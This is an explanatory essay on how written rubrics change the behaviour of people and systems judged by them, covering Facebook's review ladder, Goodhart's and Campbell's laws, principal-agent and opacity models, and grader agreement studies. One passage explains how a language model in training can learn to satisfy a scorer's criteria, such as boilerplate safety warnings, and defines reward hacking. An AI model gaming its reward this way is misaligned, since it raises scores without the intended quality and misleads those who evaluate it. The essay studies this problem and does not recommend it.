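# Writing down criteria for good work: how explicit rubrics change the behaviour of the people and systems judged by them

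## What a rubric is and what changes when one replaces gut judgement

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Many rubrics also give each criterion a weight, or describe what weak, adequate and strong work looks like. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, companies use them to rate and promote staff, and AI developers use them to score language models' answers during training. The word comes from the Latin *ruber*, red, because medieval scribes wrote section headings in red ink.

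A manager has always rated a team of engineers by gut feeling, turning an overall impression of each engineer's work into a number twice a year. Two engineers who did similar work get different ratings, and neither can find out why. So the manager writes down what good work looks like (sound designs, few faults in the finished code, help for colleagues), gives everyone a copy and rates them all against it. The ratings will probably become more consistent. The engineers also now know what to aim for, which may improve their work. But the list may also pull their work towards what it names and away from good things the manager didn't think to include.

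### Facebook's engineering ladder

Kent Beck, who created the software development method extreme programming and later worked at Facebook, spoke with one of the original designers of the company's performance review process. At the outset, people doing the same job were earning very different amounts. The designers wanted fairness above all, so they wrote a rubric for each level of the engineering ladder, the series of job grades that an engineer climbs. Over time, the descriptions of what each level required became more and more precise.

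A rating then took three steps. The engineer ticked off the expectations on the list that they had met. Their manager made a separate assessment. Finally, the company "calibrated" the ratings against those of similar engineers, so that nobody received "exceeds expectations" for work that deserved only "meets".

Beck calls the result "faux" objectivity. He complains that biased people wrote and applied the rubrics, so in practice the rating measured how well a manager told the engineer's story in the calibration meeting. He also says engineers had a reason to "twist their behavior to fit the rubric".

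He was well placed to see it. In Software Engineering Daily's interview *SEDFB 15 Transcript* (2019), he describes seven years at Facebook, from 2011 to 2018, in which he coached some 150 to 200 engineers one to one. He also received a bad review early on, and he dislikes performance reviews in general. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed. But he does not say how many engineers changed their work to fit the criteria or whether the pay gaps closed, so his account can't settle whether fairer pay outweighed the drawbacks.

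### Rubrics, checklists, targets and overall verdicts

Educators define rubrics most strictly. *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, an ASCD article for teachers, lists three essential features: evaluative criteria, which name what the judge should look at; quality definitions, which describe better and worse work on each criterion; and a scoring strategy for combining the separate judgements. A later definition in education research requires only criteria and descriptions of performance along a range of quality, since a teacher may hand out a rubric only as a guide, without computing a score from it.

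A rubric is one of several ways to judge work such as a design document, the plan that engineers often write before coding so that colleagues can criticise it. A rubric for design documents might include a criterion on risks with three levels: the document names no risks; it lists some; it lists them and explains how the team would notice and handle each one. A checklist would record only whether the document has a section on risks. A numerical target might be four documents a quarter, which can be checked without reading them. In a holistic judgement, the reader gives the document a single verdict, such as "strong" or "weak", without scoring listed criteria.

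These forms differ in how easily someone can meet them without doing good work. A heading can pass the checklist, and four thin documents can hit the target. To reach the top level of the rubric, an engineer has to persuade a reader that the explanation is sound. That is harder to fake, but it is also harder for two readers to score the same way, so a manager who rewrites a criterion to make scoring more uniform may also make it easier to fake.

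People use the word "rubric" loosely. Facebook's ladder described levels, but engineers still treated it as a checklist. Many of the rubrics developers use to train language models are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria, which a strict educator would call checklists. Rubrics also differ in scope. A general rubric fits a type of task, such as writing persuasive essays. A task-specific rubric may list the facts that a good answer to one question should contain, in which case a teacher can't show it to students beforehand without giving away the answer.

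Every criterion is a proxy, something a judge can score in place of the quality they care about. Some proxies are closer to that quality than others. In *Measuring developer productivity*, Beck and Orosz divide software work into effort (planning and coding), output (the finished feature), outcome (a change in customer behaviour) and impact (the revenue and other value the company gets back). Effort and output are easy to measure and to credit to one person, but they are also the easiest to raise without benefiting anyone. Profit, a measure of impact, gives everyone in the company the same aim, but nobody can work out how much of it each engineer earned.

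### Two effects of writing the criteria down

Writing down criteria helps a manager even if nobody else sees them, because unwritten judgement varies from judge to judge and from day to day, and a list reduces that variation. This was the original purpose of rubrics. In 1912 Milo Hillegas published a scale for the quality of schoolchildren's compositions, an early attempt to make teachers' marks more objective, and for most of the twentieth century rubrics were tools for examiners. In the 1990s the American educator Grant Wiggins and others argued, partly on moral grounds, that students should see the criteria too.

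Besides making judges more consistent, written criteria can change what people do once they see them. How people change determines whether the criteria improve their work or only their scores. The two effects call for different evidence. To test consistency, a researcher can have two judges score the same work and compare their marks, though two managers who both overvalue long documents will agree and still be wrong. To test whether the work has improved, a researcher has to compare work done with and without knowledge of the criteria, using some measure of quality other than the rubric score. Beck doubts that the ladder made Facebook's judges any more objective, but he thinks it changed the engineers anyway.

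### Four responses

Someone who wants a better score has four ways to get one, and can mix them.

| Response | Example in the manager's team | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Better work | An engineer learns to plan for failures, and the team's systems break less often | Rises |
| Effort substitution | An engineer polishes designs and stops clearing out old code, which the list omits | Rises where the list looks, falls elsewhere |
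| Meeting the wording but not the point | An engineer puts the heading "Risks" above two empty sentences | Stays the same, or falls because of the wasted time |
| False reporting | An engineer reports a test that nobody ran | Stays the same, while the record becomes wrong |

Only better work raises quality as the manager intended. Effort substitution, which means shifting effort from unrewarded parts of a job to rewarded ones, may still be acceptable if the list covers what matters most. Gaming means raising a score in ways that do not serve the purpose of the scoring, and it includes false reporting and meeting the wording of a criterion but not its point.

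The score goes up in all four cases, so you can't tell from a higher score which one happened. For example, Beck told Software Engineering Daily that the engineers he coached were twice as likely as comparable colleagues to be promoted in the following year. That could be because they became better engineers or because they became better at getting through reviews.

Each of the less welcome responses occurred at Facebook, now Meta. Beck's *Performance Review Incentives* describes effort substitution, in which engineers turned to work that would show up in a review and away from work that would not, however important it was. He grew to hate the question "Is that OKR work?", where OKR stands for objectives and key results, the goals that a company sets for a period. Early in a review period engineers could take risks, but as the end came near they needed work that would produce evidence within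 three months, then two, then one. Vague criteria did not remove the incentive to work for the review. Careers at Facebook depended on "impact", and in the 2019 interview Beck worried that people chasing it looked for gains and paid too little attention to the harm a change might do.

In a recent case at the same company, employees met the measure but missed its point. 龙 reports in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that engineers' use of AI tokens was one of the hundreds of figures Meta's performance system tracked. Tokens are the small units of text that language models take in and produce. Some employees thought heavy use meant a good rating, so they used up tokens to raise their counts, a habit that became known as "tokenmaxxing". In September 2026 two executives told engineers that the company would not judge them by token counts, and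 that managers should look at the quality and speed of their work and the complexity and breadth of the problems. Meta disputes part of the story. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, quotes a spokesman who said that the company had always assessed people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews. If so, some employees inflated their token counts only because they mistakenly believed that the counts affected their ratings.

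Beck and Orosz describe how a survey at Facebook led to false reporting. The company began asking its developers how they felt about their work, and for about a year the answers were useful. Then someone combined them into an overall score to track trends, which worked for another year. The year after that, the score began to appear in managers' performance reviews as a passing compliment. Finally it became a goal, such as moving from 4.2 to 4.5 within a review period, and each director's score became the average of the scores of the managers below. Directors pressured managers, and managers offered their engineers a rating of "exceeds expectations" in return for a 5 on the survey. By the end, the company knew less about how its developers felt than when it started.

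The survey had worked well for years before anyone's career depended on it. Beck and Orosz make the same point about a measure that engineers can use on themselves. They argue that an engineer who resolves to merge one code change a day will tend to make smaller and cleaner changes, but that the same count would be a disaster if a manager used it to judge engineers, because it would punish anyone who slowed down to learn something new or to help another team.

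### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People usually quote Goodhart's law in response to stories like these. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when the authorities rely on it as a means of control. The regularity depends on how people have been behaving, and when a government starts to steer by it, people adjust, so it may disappear even if no one cheats. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audit in British universities and drew on Keith Hoskin's work on accountability.

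The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors were paid to teach disadvantaged children according to the children's gains on a test, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence, but lost their value once the score became the aim.

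Both laws describe a tendency (Goodhart's words are "will tend to"), but neither specifies when it sets in or how large it is. Campbell did say that more use leads to more corruption, but he described his evidence as predominantly anecdotal, and his paper contains apparent exceptions. One is the cost-of-living index, which already informed American policy when he wrote. He judged it relatively immune to distortion and wanted researchers to find out why. Both men were also writing about numbers, and it is not obvious that their laws apply as strongly to a criterion that a reader has to interpret.

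Despite his complaints, Beck writes in *Incentives*, a round-up of his essays on the subject, that incentives "only change behavior at the margins". He advises people not to worry much about a review when hardly anyone loses a job over it and the best rating brings a raise of 5% instead of 2%. A manager cannot tell from the two laws alone whether handing out the list was a mistake.

### How a model learns criteria it never reads

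Engineers can read the list, but a language model in training may never be given it. The model produces text one fragment at a time, and its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each next fragment is. To train it by reward, developers have it produce several answers to the same request, score each answer, and adjust the parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable, repeating the process many times. The rubric may go only to the scorer, which is often a second language model. If answers that end with a safety warning score slightly higher, warnings will become more common, because each adjustment reinforces whatever the better-scoring answers had in common. The model can thus learn to satisfy the criterion without receiving it as text. The warnings may be useful, or they may be boilerplate that the scorer accepts. Researchers call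 it reward hacking when a trained model's reward rises while the intended quality stays flat or falls.

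## What economic theory predicts when criteria are stated

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws predict that engineers will bend their work towards the manager's list, but not how far, or whether the list is still worth having. Economists study this with principal-agent models, in which a principal, such as an employer, wants work done and an agent, such as an employee, does it. The principal sees only part of what the agent does, so pay has to depend on whatever the principal can measure. Most of these models are about money, but the reasoning also applies to a promotion, a course grade or anything else that people want and that depends on a score.

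### One task that is easy to measure and one that isn't

In the standard models of the 1980s, the agent had a single task. The main drawback of paying for results in these models was that results depend partly on luck, and people who dislike risk want extra money for bearing it. That didn't explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) found an explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* by giving the agent several tasks.

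Their leading example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and pupils' writing and speaking.

In the model, a teacher decides how much effort to put into basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂). The effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂) and is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school. The school can't observe the effort, only a test score, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck. It pays the teacher a fixed sum plus αx, where α is the strength of the incentive, or the extra pay for each extra point. If α is zero, the teacher earns a fixed wage.

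The teacher keeps adding effort on basic skills until a little more would cost as much as it earns. The school anticipates this and chooses the α that leaves the largest benefit after subtracting the teacher's effort and the burden of risk. When effort on one task has no bearing on the cost of the other, the best choice is

α = B₁ / (1 + rσ²C₁₁)

Here B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, r is how much the teacher dislikes risk, σ² is the variance in the score due to luck, and C₁₁ is how quickly further effort on basic skills gets harder for the teacher. If luck doesn't affect the score, or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the school should pay the teacher the full value of the extra effort.

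But a teacher who spends the afternoon on drill has less time and energy for anything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom represent this with C₁₂, the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of adding effort to the other. If the test doesn't pick up higher-order thinking at all, the best choice becomes

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The new term in the numerator, B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, is the value of the teaching that the incentive displaces. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on higher-order thinking, each worth B₂. For example, an extra hour of drill might displace half an hour of higher-order teaching, with an hour of either worth $100 to the school. Leaving risk aside, the school should then pay $50 for the extra hour of drill, not $100. If an hour of higher-order teaching is worth $300, the formula gives $100 − $150 = −$50, a fine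 for good test scores. A teacher could avoid the fine by deliberately letting pupils do badly, so the best the school can do is pay nothing for scores, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

In the opposite case, where pupils who know the basics are easier to teach to think, C₁₂ is negative, and the formula implies that the school should reward test scores more strongly than it would if basic skills were the only concern. The dispute over teachers' pay therefore depends partly on how teaching the basics affects teaching pupils to think, which economic theory can't determine.

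Holmstrom and Milgrom model a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder's tiredness depends only on total effort, however the builder divides it, and that the builder is happy to work up to some limit without extra pay. They also assume a punctual job done without care is worth nothing to the owner.

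Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads a builder to put all their attention into speed, because speed earns more and is no more tiring than care. The owner gets a worthless job. If punctuality is penalised instead, the builder never finishes. With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour speed or care and will divide their time between them however the owner asks. The fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

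Under the fixed wage, the owner still tells the builder what good work is. So the model is an argument against attaching large rewards to an incomplete list, not against writing or sharing one. That fits Beck's advice not to worry much about reviews when little depends on them.

The builder's all-or-nothing response comes from the assumption that only total effort is tiring. Someone who gets bored or careless after hours on the same task would shift only part of their effort in response to a small bonus. In that case the best incentive may be weak rather than zero.

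Holmstrom and Milgrom compared their predictions with how firms paid people. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the company at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. The model accounts for the difference. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the restaurant and has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager on a large commission might run the restaurant down to raise this year's sales. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives.

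These patterns fit the theory, but they may fit other theories too. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves offer a second reason why home renovation contracts seldom reward punctuality. Owners keep changing the design, which would void any deadline.

They also propose dividing the work differently as an alternative to weak incentives. One person takes the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards for results, and another takes the rest on a fixed wage. A school could have separate teachers for basic skills and higher-order thinking. This division is harder when the easily measured qualities and the others have to appear in the same piece of work, as in a design document.

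### When the measure and the goal come apart

The test in the teaching example measured something the school wanted. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, analysed pay that depends on something other than the employer's real objective. Such pay generally fails to draw out the best effort, even from an agent who is indifferent to risk. How badly it fails depends on how far the actions that raise the measure also raise what the employer values.

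That is a stricter test than asking whether the measure and the value have been correlated in the past. Engineers who write long design documents may well build more reliable systems when nobody's rating depends on length. But an engineer can lengthen a document without thinking any harder, so once ratings depend on length, the correlation will break down, as Goodhart described.

Holmstrom and Milgrom, discussing Baker's work, note that an employer whose accounting system gives the wrong weights to different sources of profit does best to weaken incentives. A rubric with the wrong weights presents the same problem.

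### A writer with ten hours

A writer divides 10 hours of work on an article between checking facts (a hours) and covering the topics on a list (b hours). The true value of the article is √(ab), so each kind of work makes the other more valuable, and an article with no checked facts is worth nothing, however many topics it covers. The rubric score is 0.9√b + 0.1√a, which gives topics nine times the weight of facts, perhaps because topics are easy to tick off and facts are slow to verify.

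If the writer splits the time evenly, the value is √25 = 5 and the score is 0.9√5 + 0.1√5, or about 2.24. A writer who wants the highest score will move time from facts to topics for as long as the score keeps rising. At the best split, a further minute adds the same amount to the score wherever the writer spends it:

0.9/(2√b) = 0.1/(2√a), so √b/√a = 9 and b/a = 81

The writer therefore spends about 9.88 hours on topics and 0.12 hours (seven minutes) on facts. The score rises to 2.86, and the value falls to 1.10. Because of the square roots, the ratio of hours is the square of the ratio of weights, so a weighting of nine to one divides the time 81 to one.

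This writer has faked nothing, since the topics are all there and the rubric measures them accurately. The loss comes entirely from the writer shifting effort toward what the rubric rewards most, and its size depends heavily on how wrong the rubric's weights are.

| Weight on topics | Weight on facts | Hours on facts | Highest score | Value of the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 5.00 |
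| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.08 | 2.28 | 4.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.55 | 2.41 | 3.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 2.61 | 2.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 2.86 | 1.10 |

An even split scores 2.24 under any of these weightings. A slightly inaccurate rubric lowers the article's value only a little. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, lower it by less than a tenth.

The damage also depends on how hard the writer tries to raise the score. Under the 0.9 weighting, a writer who spends one hour on facts and nine on topics scores 2.80, which is already about nine-tenths of the possible gain, and produces an article worth 3. Gaining the last tenth lowers the article's value by another 1.9 points, nearly as much as the first nine-tenths did. A writer who has little to gain from the score, or who takes some pride in the article, might well stop early, which is another reason why weak rewards do less damage.

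The example so far assumes that the writer works 10 hours under every rubric, but a rubric may also persuade people to work longer, as supporters of test-based pay expected of teachers. Whether the extra hours make up for a lopsided division of time depends on the rubric's weights. At a split of 81 to one, the writer would need about 46 hours to produce as much value as 10 evenly divided hours. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, an extra 50 minutes would be enough.

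The author of the rubric can also restore the even split by changing how the points combine. If the writer's pay depends on the smaller of a and b, an extra hour on whichever task is ahead earns nothing, so the writer works on the one that is behind and ends with five hours on each. A judge who sees only the results, √a and √b, gets the same outcome by paying for the smaller result.

The original rubric used additive scoring, which sums the weights of the criteria met, so covering plenty of topics could make up for leaving facts unchecked. Basing the reward on the smaller of the two results prevents this. This method closely resembles conjunctive scoring, which gives credit for a group of criteria only when the work meets all of them. Equal weights would also have worked here, but only because both kinds of work earn points at the same rate. If topics earned points faster, equal weights would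 lead the writer to favour them again, while rewarding the smaller result would keep the two results equal.

Both remedies require someone to score the fact-checking. If nobody can, the score depends only on the topics covered, so the writer checks no facts and the article is worthless, like the renovation that was finished on time but done carelessly.

A manager might then use judgement to cover what the measures miss. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994) models firms that combine objective measures with assessments that no court could check. Employees have to trust the firm to pay the bonus that an honest assessment would give, and the firm will do so only if the continuing relationship is worth more than the money it would save by refusing. Better objective measures can destroy this trust, because a firm that can manage well enough without it has less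 to lose. They can also strengthen it by making the relationship more valuable, and then the firm should put more weight on judgement. A manager with a good rubric may therefore be better able to use discretion than one with no rubric.

### Which kinds of effort a score can bring about

Both of the writer's tasks were useful, but people who want a higher score can often use useless methods too, and these may be quicker. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) worked out which kinds of effort a scoring rule can bring about. In their model, someone has a fixed amount of effort and several ways to spend it. The judge sees only the resulting features, such as marks, and several kinds of effort can raise the same mark. The judge may combine the features in any way, as long as better features never lower the score.

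In their example, a student's grade in a class depends on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds two points to each mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds three points to the test mark only, and an hour of looking up homework answers adds three points to the homework mark only.

Dishonesty raises either mark alone faster than studying does. The teacher can still get the student to spend all their time studying, because an hour of study raises both marks, and matching it would take 80 minutes of dishonesty: 40 of cheating and 40 of looking up answers. If marks rise in proportion to effort, this works only when the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade. Outside that range, the student does best to put all their effort into faking whichever mark counts more.

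If an hour of study added only one point to each mark, the student could get the same result from 20 minutes of each kind of dishonesty and have 20 minutes left over. No set of weights, or any other formula based on the marks, would then lead the student to study, because the teacher sees only the marks and dishonesty can always earn the same ones in less time.

In general, the teacher divides the effect of studying on the test score by the effect of cheating on that score, does the same for homework, and adds the two fractions. If the sum is at least 1, some set of weights will lead the student to spend all their effort on studying. If it is below 1, no permissible rule will lead the student to study at all. The sum is 4/3 in the version with two points per hour and 2/3 in the version with one.

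Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a similar result for any number of activities and features. They also show that if any permissible rule can induce a particular division of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. So when a rubric produces the wrong kind of effort, its author should check whether different weights could work before designing a complicated formula. If no weights work, the author has to change what the judge sees or make the useless methods harder. For example, the teacher could supervise the test more closely or add an oral examination that only study would help with.

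The theorem assumes that the judge knows how each kind of effort turns into marks, and it deals with one student at a time. Students in a class find different things easy, so weights that work for one may not work for another. The best-developed argument for keeping the weights secret starts from that difficulty.

### Hiding the weights

In 1830 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of their field the examination would test. This, he argued, would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Schools still use this method in unseen examinations. Students know the syllabus but not the questions, so their safest plan is to learn the whole syllabus.

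Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out the conditions under which opacity is beneficial. Under opacity, people know the criteria they will be judged by but are uncertain how much each one will count.

Their model again has two tasks. The employer can measure both, though luck affects the measurements, and gains more from decent work on both than from excellent work on one and none on the other. Each agent finds one task easier, and only the agent knows which. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome, where λ is greater than 1. For instance, a manager might want every engineer both to build new features and to repair old faults, without knowing which engineers find repairs easier.

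A manager who knew which task each engineer finds harder could publish a different weighting for each engineer, paying λ times as much for the harder task, where λ is how many times harder the engineer finds it. The two tasks would then be equally worthwhile, and the engineer would be willing to do both. If the manager doesn't know this and publishes equal weights, each engineer does only the task they find easier.

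Letting engineers choose between two published weightings doesn't solve the problem. The manager means the weighting that pays extra for repairs to attract engineers who find repairs hard. But it is even more attractive to those who find repairs easy, who would choose it and do only repairs. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published weighted sums can induce both types of agent to work on both tasks. This is true even when λ is only just above 1, meaning that agents have only a slight private preference between the tasks.

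Now suppose the manager announces that a coin flip after the work is finished will determine which task counts. Each unit of work on the chosen task pays $100, and an engineer has time for about 10 units. An engineer who only builds features will receive either $1,000 or nothing, while one who does five units of each task will receive $500 for certain. The average is the same, so an engineer who dislikes risk will prefer the even split, unless the harder task takes too much extra effort.

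If the task that loses the toss counts for nothing, and the agent does some work on both, the difference between the two efforts is

(ln λ) / (rβ)

where r measures the dislike of risk and β is the rate of pay on the chosen task. The work becomes more lopsided as one task gets easier relative to the other, and more even as people become more cautious or the stakes rise. Experimenters have since tested random rewards of this kind in the laboratory.

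Uncertainty is unpleasant for people who dislike risk, so the employer has to offer higher average pay to make up for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that this extra cost makes opacity worse than a suitable published scheme if any one of three conditions fails:

- The agent must know something that the employer doesn't about which task is easier. Otherwise the employer can publish weights that correct for the difference.
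- The agent must dislike risk enough to spread effort over both tasks. Someone indifferent to risk will do only the easier task and accept the result of the coin toss.
- The employer's need for balance must outweigh the agent's advantage in the easier task. If it doesn't, specialising is efficient and there is little to prevent.

Even when all three hold, the drawbacks of opacity may outweigh its benefits. Opacity works best when agents only slightly prefer one task to the other, or when they strongly dislike risk and luck has little effect on the measurements. It also works well when luck hardly affects the measurements at all, or affects both in nearly the same way. In extreme versions of these cases, the employer does almost as well as if it were common knowledge which task each agent finds easier.

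The argument assumes aversion to risk, which limits how far it extends beyond people. A language model trained to raise its average reward is not risk-averse, so if developers omit criteria at random during training, any benefit must have another cause.

Ederer and colleagues compare hidden weights only with published rules that are weighted sums. They acknowledge that an employer free to use any formula could publish one that gave agents the same incentives as the coin toss at lower cost. They set such formulas aside because they expect them to be complicated and hard for people to understand.

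Ederer and colleagues also consider an employer who chooses the weights after seeing the results, which works at least as well as choosing them by coin toss. An employer who wants to keep the wage bill down will reward whichever task the agent neglected. If the other task counts for nothing, the agent's pay depends on the smaller of the two results. That rule is easy to explain, and the employer could have announced it at the start. The argument for hiding the weights is therefore in large part an argument against additive scoring.

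### When disclosure helps the judge

The employer in that model hides how much each useful task counts. Employers also hide criteria that have nothing to do with the quality of the work, because they expect people to fake them. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that an employer can gain by revealing such a criterion even though everyone will then fake it.

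In their model, a firm wants to hire talented people at a fixed wage but can't observe talent, so it looks at two features. Education is a causal feature: it makes people more productive, and talented people can acquire it more easily. The other feature is only correlated with talent, as wearing glasses would be if talented applicants happened to wear them more often. Applicants can change this feature with almost no effort, but they don't know which such feature the firm uses unless the firm tells them.

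An example that satisfies the model's assumptions illustrates how disclosure can be profitable. Of 100 applicants, 50 are talented. The wage is $40,000. A talented worker produces $60,000, an untalented one produces nothing, and education adds $20,000 to either worker's output. Education costs a talented person $20,000 and anyone else more than $40,000. The hidden feature is present in 80% of the talented applicants and 20% of the others.

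If the firm keeps the feature secret, talented applicants already have an 80% chance of a job and don't bother with education. The firm hires everyone who has the feature, 40 talented people and 10 others. They produce $2.4 million and cost $2 million in wages, which leaves a profit of $400,000.

If the firm reveals the feature, all 100 applicants acquire it, so it no longer distinguishes them. The talented applicants then stand out by getting an education, which the others can't afford for a job at that wage. The firm hires the 50 educated applicants, who produce $4 million, and its profit rises to $2 million.

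Applicants do worse under disclosure. A talented applicant could previously expect 80% of $40,000, or $32,000, and now gets $20,000, which is the $40,000 salary minus the $20,000 cost of education. An untalented applicant previously had a one-in-five chance of a job and now has no chance. Wang and colleagues find that in most of the cases where the firm prefers disclosure, the applicants prefer secrecy.

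The result depends on disclosure changing whether applicants get an education. If they would make the same choice either way, the firm gains nothing from disclosure and usually loses information. If education is cheap enough that both talented and untalented applicants get it after disclosure, the firm can no longer tell them apart, and it benefits only if education raises output enough to make up for that. If all of the talented applicants and some of the untalented ones were already getting an education under secrecy, the firm never gains from disclosure.

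A firm that privately promised to stop using the hidden feature would be tempted to break that promise once the applications arrived, because the feature would still help it pick out talent. Applicants who expected this would have less reason to invest in education. Publishing the feature removes the temptation by making the feature useless for picking out talent.

The two models give different advice because the employers in them hide different things. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, every criterion describes work that the employer wants, and uncertainty about the weights keeps people from neglecting any of it. In the hiring model, the hidden criterion is a substitute for evidence of useful effort, and keeping it secret lets talented people get by without making that effort. The hiring model therefore gives a manager a reason to publish or drop any rubric criterion that only correlates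 with good engineering.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that people who judge others exaggerate the danger of disclosing their criteria, because serious gaming is usually possible only when the proxies are fairly weak. A good proxy tends to be causally connected to the quality it stands for, so people can raise the proxy only by raising the quality. Disclosure makes harmful gaming much more likely only if the proxy leaves room for gaming, people can change the characteristic in question, the change is worthwhile for them, and it improves the proxy without improving what the proxy stands for.

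A criterion that asks for a section headed "Risks" in a design document passes all four tests, so an engineer who knows about it can easily game it. A criterion that asks how the team would notice and handle each risk mostly fails the last test, because the usual way to write a convincing answer is to think about the risks. On this view, a manager's fear of showing engineers the rubric is a sign that some of the criteria are poor.

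Cofone and Strandburg make a legal and conceptual argument and don't measure how often real proxies are weak. The writer's rubric also shows that examining the criteria one at a time isn't enough. It measured topics and facts accurately but still led to a poor article, because the total score was a bad proxy for the article's value. Hiding the weights might have helped if the writer had then assumed the weights were equal, but correcting them would have been more dependable.

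Cofone and Strandburg's more distinctive point is that judges have interests of their own. A company that screens job applicants may say it keeps its criteria secret to prevent gaming, but secrecy also protects it from questions about errors and bias. They therefore want regulators to treat such claims with suspicion, and they point out that disclosure can be partial. A company could give the full details to an auditor and only some of them to applicants. Bentham's examiners would also have disclosed only part, since candidates would have known the field but not which part of it the examination would cover.

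## How people and models behave when the standard is unwritten

If a manager dropped a rubric because engineers might tailor their work to it, the engineers would still want good ratings, and the manager would still have to rate them, now by gut feeling. Whether a rubric is worth its drawbacks therefore depends on how much judges differ when they have no written criteria, and on what people do to win them over.

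### How much judges disagree

In 1961 Paul Diederich and colleagues asked 53 people from several professions to grade 300 essays, and gave them no criteria. Every essay received at least five different grades. English teachers agreed with one another most, but their grades had an average correlation of only 0.41, where 1 means that two readers' grades rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The average among business executives was 0.22. The readers fell into five groups that in effect used different unwritten rubrics, each giving the most weight to ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording.

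*Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) collects studies showing that marks vary widely even when all the judges are teachers. In a 1912 study, 142 teachers marked the same two English papers out of 100, giving one paper marks from 60 to 97 and the other from 50 to 97. Almost a century later, a similar study of teachers with special training in assessing writing produced marks from 50 to 93. Individual teachers are also inconsistent. In a 1930 study, 61 teachers marked the same history and geography work twice, 11 weeks apart, and on most assignments only about a quarter gave the same mark both times.

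These studies may exaggerate the problem. The 1912 tasks were poor by modern standards, and in most of the studies teachers marked work by strangers, whereas a teacher who has taught a pupil for a year has more evidence to judge from.

Rubrics reduce the disagreement, but often not by enough. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, concluded that rubrics can lead judges to a fairly similar view of students' work. But Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review, as reported by Jönsson and Balan, found that most assessments were not acceptably reliable even when the judges had rubrics. A later review by Brookhart and Chen found that rubrics can give reliable results if the criteria are clear and focused and the judges are adequately trained.

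Experience alone does not ensure that judges apply the same standard. In *How Raters Differ*, Sollerman had six experienced teachers use the same rubrics to rate 74 students' reasoning, communication and method in Swedish oral mathematics tests. The teachers seldom chose exactly the same level, and they were not always within one level of each other. Many of the differences were systematic, such as one teacher being consistently stricter than another. An organisation can correct for that kind of difference once it knows about it, but not for a judge whose standard changes from day to day.

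How judges reach a verdict also affects how much they agree. Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading four 12-year-olds, each of whom had written four texts in English as a foreign language. Thirteen teachers graded each text as it arrived and used those grades to decide on a final one. The other 11 read all the texts at once and gave only a final grade. Agreement was 66% in the first group and 46% in the second. This suggests that combining several small judgements produces more consistent grades than making one large one. The experiment doesn't compare grading with and without a rubric, because both groups had the official grading criteria.

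Both groups ranked the students in nearly the same order, though with only four students there was little room to disagree about it. The teachers disagreed mainly about how good a student had to be to earn a particular grade.

### Structured and unstructured interviews

Hiring is a harder test than agreement, because employers can find out later who did the job well. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an impression. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale.

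Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare their 2022 estimates of how well each kind of interview predicts job performance with Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimates. Each estimate is a correlation between candidates' interview scores and their job performance. The last column applies the 2022 estimates to a choice between two candidates picked at random, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves.

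| Interview | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | How often the higher-scoring candidate does the job better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Unstructured | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

An unstructured interview is right about 56% of the time and a structured one about 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

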